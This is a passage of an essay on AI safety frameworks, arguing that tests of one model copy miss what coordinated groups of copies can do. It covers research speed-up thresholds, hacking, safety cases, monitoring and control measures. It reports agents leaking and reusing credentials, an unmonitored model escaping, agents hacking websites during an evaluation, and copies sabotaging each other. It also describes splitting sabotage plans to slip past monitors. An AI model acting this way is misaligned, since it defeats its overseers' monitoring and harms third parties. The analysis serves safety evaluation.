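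Suppose in a normal year, computing power for training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together give ninefold growth. At twice the rate, a company would get two years' growth in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

One copy could hardly have such an effect, so the rate of progress reflects the work of all the copies, minus the time lost to duplicated effort, serial steps and waiting for chips. Measuring that rate therefore doesn't require extrapolating from one copy to 30,000. Anthropic also notes that doubling researchers' productivity isn't the same as doubling the rate of progress.

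The condition about cost implicitly limits the number of copies. Suppose a researcher costs $2,000 a day and a copy costs $100. Up to 100 copies could then replace each researcher at a competitive cost. If the price of a copy falls to $10, the limit rises to 1,000 copies, and the same model may cross a threshold it missed before.

OpenAI's framework has a similar threshold. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. But a model can also reach it by being a superhuman research agent, and a single copy could pass that test. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that can automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at about the same cost.

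Thresholds like these still have gaps:

- The cause of a speed-up may be unclear. Anthropic distinguishes automation from other causes, such as more computing power. If it ran ten times as many copies of an old model and progress doubled, both would be responsible.
- AI could be making research much faster without crossing the threshold. If progress would have halved without AI and AI restores it to the old rate, Anthropic doesn't count this as an acceleration. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a constant rate is weak evidence of that.
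- The developer learns only what its own copies can do. A government that steals the model may have more chips or a different goal.

Thresholds for hacking usually don't state or imply a number of copies. In its account of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI gives one definition of its Critical level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Suppose each attempt by a model has a 1% chance of doing this to a given system. With one attempt on each of 100 systems, the model would break into one on average, but with 300 attempts on each, it would break into about 95. Whether it can exploit "many" systems therefore depends on how many attempts it gets, which the definition doesn't specify.

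### Adding up the risk from every computation

Misalignment means roughly that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report defines it as a property of a single computation that a model performs in a given context. The total risk is then the expected harm from all misaligned computations that safeguards don't prevent.

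Adding up the expected harm from every run takes some account of the number of copies. If each run has the same small chance of causing harm, ten times as many runs cause ten times as much harm on average. But the total is harder to estimate when copies interact. In the July attack, one agent published credentials and others used them. The harm from the first agent's action depended on how many other agents could read its message, so testing that agent alone would not reveal the harm.

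Harm can also occur without any computation that meets the definition. Mowshowitz relays Nate Soares's objection that an AI could do damage by carelessly starting many helper agents, even if its aims were fine. The Risk Report deliberately excludes honest mistakes like this.

As part of the report's case, Anthropic makes an inability argument, claiming that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning in ways that monitors can't see. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It also argues that a model would have to think at length about a serious act of sabotage, so monitors would probably catch it at least once. More copies would give monitors more chances to catch such reasoning, but a group could divide the planning so that each copy's reasoning contained only a small part of the plan.

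Monitoring also works only if someone reads the right runs. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's agents had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that three of these cases involved hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had a 98% chance of missing all three.

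Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of such incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also saw signs of faster automated research. Model 2, the strongest model in the report, is for internal use only. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A framework that applied only to public releases would not cover Model 2, however many copies Anthropic ran.

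METR agreed with Anthropic's February report that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but said the evidence was inadequate to establish this.

### An inability safety case in full

Clymer and colleagues begin a safety case by defining the system and its setting, and then identify unacceptable outcomes. Goemans and colleagues give a more detailed template for safety cases about hacking. They start with risk models, which describe who might attack what and how. They then choose proxy tasks and test conditions, and use the results to support the claim that the model adds no unacceptable risk.

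A developer that followed these templates might argue as follows that releasing a model won't help anyone break into well-defended company networks:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. We have identified the realistic ways in which the model could cause this harm. | Reviews by security experts and records of past attacks |
| 2. Anyone using the model in these ways would need it to do something at least as hard as our proxy tasks. | Experts compare the tasks with real attacks |
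| 3. The model fails the proxy tasks. | Test results and logs |
| 4. We got as much out of one copy as an attacker could. | Tests without safeguards, with extra training, good tools and large budgets |
| **5. What one copy can't do, no group of copies that anyone will run can do either.** | **Usually none** |
| 6. This will remain true while the model is in use. | Regular retesting and a watch for better harnesses |

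The fifth claim fails when there are many copies. The templates cover this claim only in part, under harnesses and interactions, and don't state it in this form. Writing it out shows that even perfect evidence about one copy leaves a gap in the safety case.

A group of copies can also make the second claim false. Suppose the developer uses a proxy task with 20 steps because real attacks have 20 steps. A group that can try hundreds of routes may find one with only five. The proxy task is then harder than the attack, so the model's failure on it is little evidence that the group would fail at the attack.

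### Testing the group

A developer can replace the fifth claim with a narrower one, for example, that 30 copies with the best known harness failed by a wide margin. This works best inside a company, which knows how many copies it runs and what connects them, and could test its agents in the harness they will use.

With public access, the developer doesn't know how large the biggest group of copies will be, or how well its users will organise it. If someone steals the weights, the size of the group depends on the thief's hardware. If that hardware can produce 100,000 tokens a second and each copy needs 50, the thief can run 2,000 copies, far more than a test with 30 would cover.

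Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case. A group test covers only the harnesses that exist at the time, and the developer can't withdraw the model when somebody publishes a better harness.

### Capping the group

The developer could instead limit how many copies run, how much they spend or whether they can communicate. It would then have to show that the limit holds against people or agents trying to get around it.

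A limit on the number of copies running at once isn't enough, because attempts accumulate. Ten copies that each make one attempt a day will make 3,000 attempts in 300 days. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 95%. The limit therefore has to cover the total number of attempts over the whole period, as well as old notes that let new copies continue earlier work.

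If the model is open to the public, the developer must also recognise when different accounts belong to the same group. If each account can run ten copies, an attacker with 100 accounts can run 1,000. Limits on communication are even harder to enforce, because the attacker can use a computer that the developer doesn't control to pass messages between copies.

A company has more control over its own copies, but the July attack described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) showed that intending to isolate copies isn't evidence that they are isolated.

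A developer can test isolation by giving one copy in each pair a secret word and telling it to pass the word to the other. But even if 300 pairs fail, the chance of success could still be about 1% per pair. At that rate, 1,200 copies split into 600 separate pairs would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success. The developer therefore also needs evidence from the system's design, for example that no service lets one copy store anything that another can read.

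No limit set by the developer survives the theft or release of the weights.

### Keeping a safety margin

A safety margin allows for groups of copies that testers haven't tried. The EU Code requires a margin that accounts for possible gaps in testing and for improvements after the assessment, but it doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

Anthropic's earliest policy called for a sixfold buffer to allow for models trained with more compute. The company dropped this figure in October 2024 because the science of testing couldn't support such precise predictions. Even a reliable buffer wouldn't have shown how many copies of a model it covered, because it concerned training compute.

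For independent copies, the earlier calculation, in which covering 300 attempts took about 17,500 failures in a row, works for any number of attempts. To be 95% confident that k attempts have at most a 5% chance of even one success, the number of failures a developer needs is

n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58 × k

The developer needs to see about 58 failures in testing for every attempt it wants to cover. Covering ten attempts takes about 580 failures, and covering a million would take 58 million. Direct testing can therefore cover a small internal group, but not everything the public might do. For larger groups, the developer needs evidence that copies fail even when the task is much easier.

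The margin also has to be wider when the developer has less control over the model. Thieves can retrain a stolen model to improve its hacking. If the weights are open, anyone can retrain the model, combine it with other models or wait for cheaper chips, so the margin has to cover years of improvements.

### Relying on safeguards

A developer can also accept that the model, or a group of its copies, may be capable of harm, and argue that safeguards will prevent it. Developers already do this for some risks. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, so it could no longer rely on the model being incapable of hacking at that level. Anthropic uses filters and access controls against the production of known chemical and biological weapons.

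When the public can use a model, these safeguards have to monitor the whole group of copies, because a filter that checks one conversation at a time may miss a harmful project split into harmless pieces. The GTG-1002 attackers exploited this weakness by giving copies of Claude small tasks that looked innocent. To detect such projects, the developer would need to connect requests across conversations and accounts, which is difficult and raises privacy problems.

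A developer can monitor everything its agents do inside the company, but it has to make sure the monitoring actually happens. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in July. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost and is mandatory for its most capable training runs. Monitoring costs grow with the number of copies, so a company that can afford more copies can usually afford to monitor them too. People can't keep up with more copies in the same way, so the safety case depends on whether the automatic monitors work.

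Filters and monitoring no longer help once someone steals a model's weights, because the thief controls the software around the model, so the safety case must depend on preventing theft. When a developer releases the weights openly, users can leave out its monitoring and train away many refusals. A developer that wants to release the weights of a dangerous model therefore has little argument for safety except that the rest of the world can defend itself.

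The four repairs suit different settings:

| Repair | Public access | Internal use | Stolen weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the group | Partial, because users may run more copies | Strong | Partial, because the thief's hardware is unknown | Weak |
| Cap the group | Weak if people can use many accounts | Possible if isolation holds | Fails | Fails |
| Keep a margin | Useful, but needs easier tasks | Strong if the group is small | Must cover retraining | Must cover years of improvement |
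| Rely on safeguards | Possible if they follow the whole group | Possible if monitoring covers everything | Only by preventing theft | Mostly fails |

A developer could combine these measures for internal use by testing 300 copies, limiting the real group to 100 and monitoring all of them. Each measure could then be less effective than it would need to be on its own, as long as no single mistake could defeat all three. One such mistake would be giving agents a shared service that they could use both to communicate and to alter the monitoring logs.

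### Is it enough to assess the model?

Some people think assessing a model is enough if testers draw out its abilities well. They see a group of copies as one more harness, and OpenAI's framework and the EU Code already call for testing that matches what attackers could do. The copies also share weights, so a large enough gap in the model's knowledge will stop all of them. Assessing the model is also practical, because a developer can do it once before release, whereas users can organise copies in countless ways.

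In November 2026, the magazine Noema published the opposite view, that assessing the model isn't enough. Several results support it. A team of agents finished the game LP85, while giving one agent a larger budget didn't help, and copies in Anthropic's experiments sabotaged each other, which a single copy can't do. A model's weights also don't determine how many copies will run, what they can share or how quickly defenders will respond.

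Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as good elicitation. Testers who try large groups of copies with realistic budgets and harnesses are assessing the model and its deployment together. But testing only one copy, even with good tools, may miss even the benefit of repeated attempts. For example, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in a review of its own testing that some evaluations in the first year of its policy lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which means making several attempts and keeping the best.

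Testing one copy can be enough when it fails by a very wide margin, for example if it can't complete the first step even with hints. It isn't enough when the copy sometimes succeeds, runs out of budget while still improving, or fails in a way that another copy could learn from. In those cases, the claim that the model can't do the task is incomplete unless the developer states how many copies it tested, their total budget, and how they could communicate.
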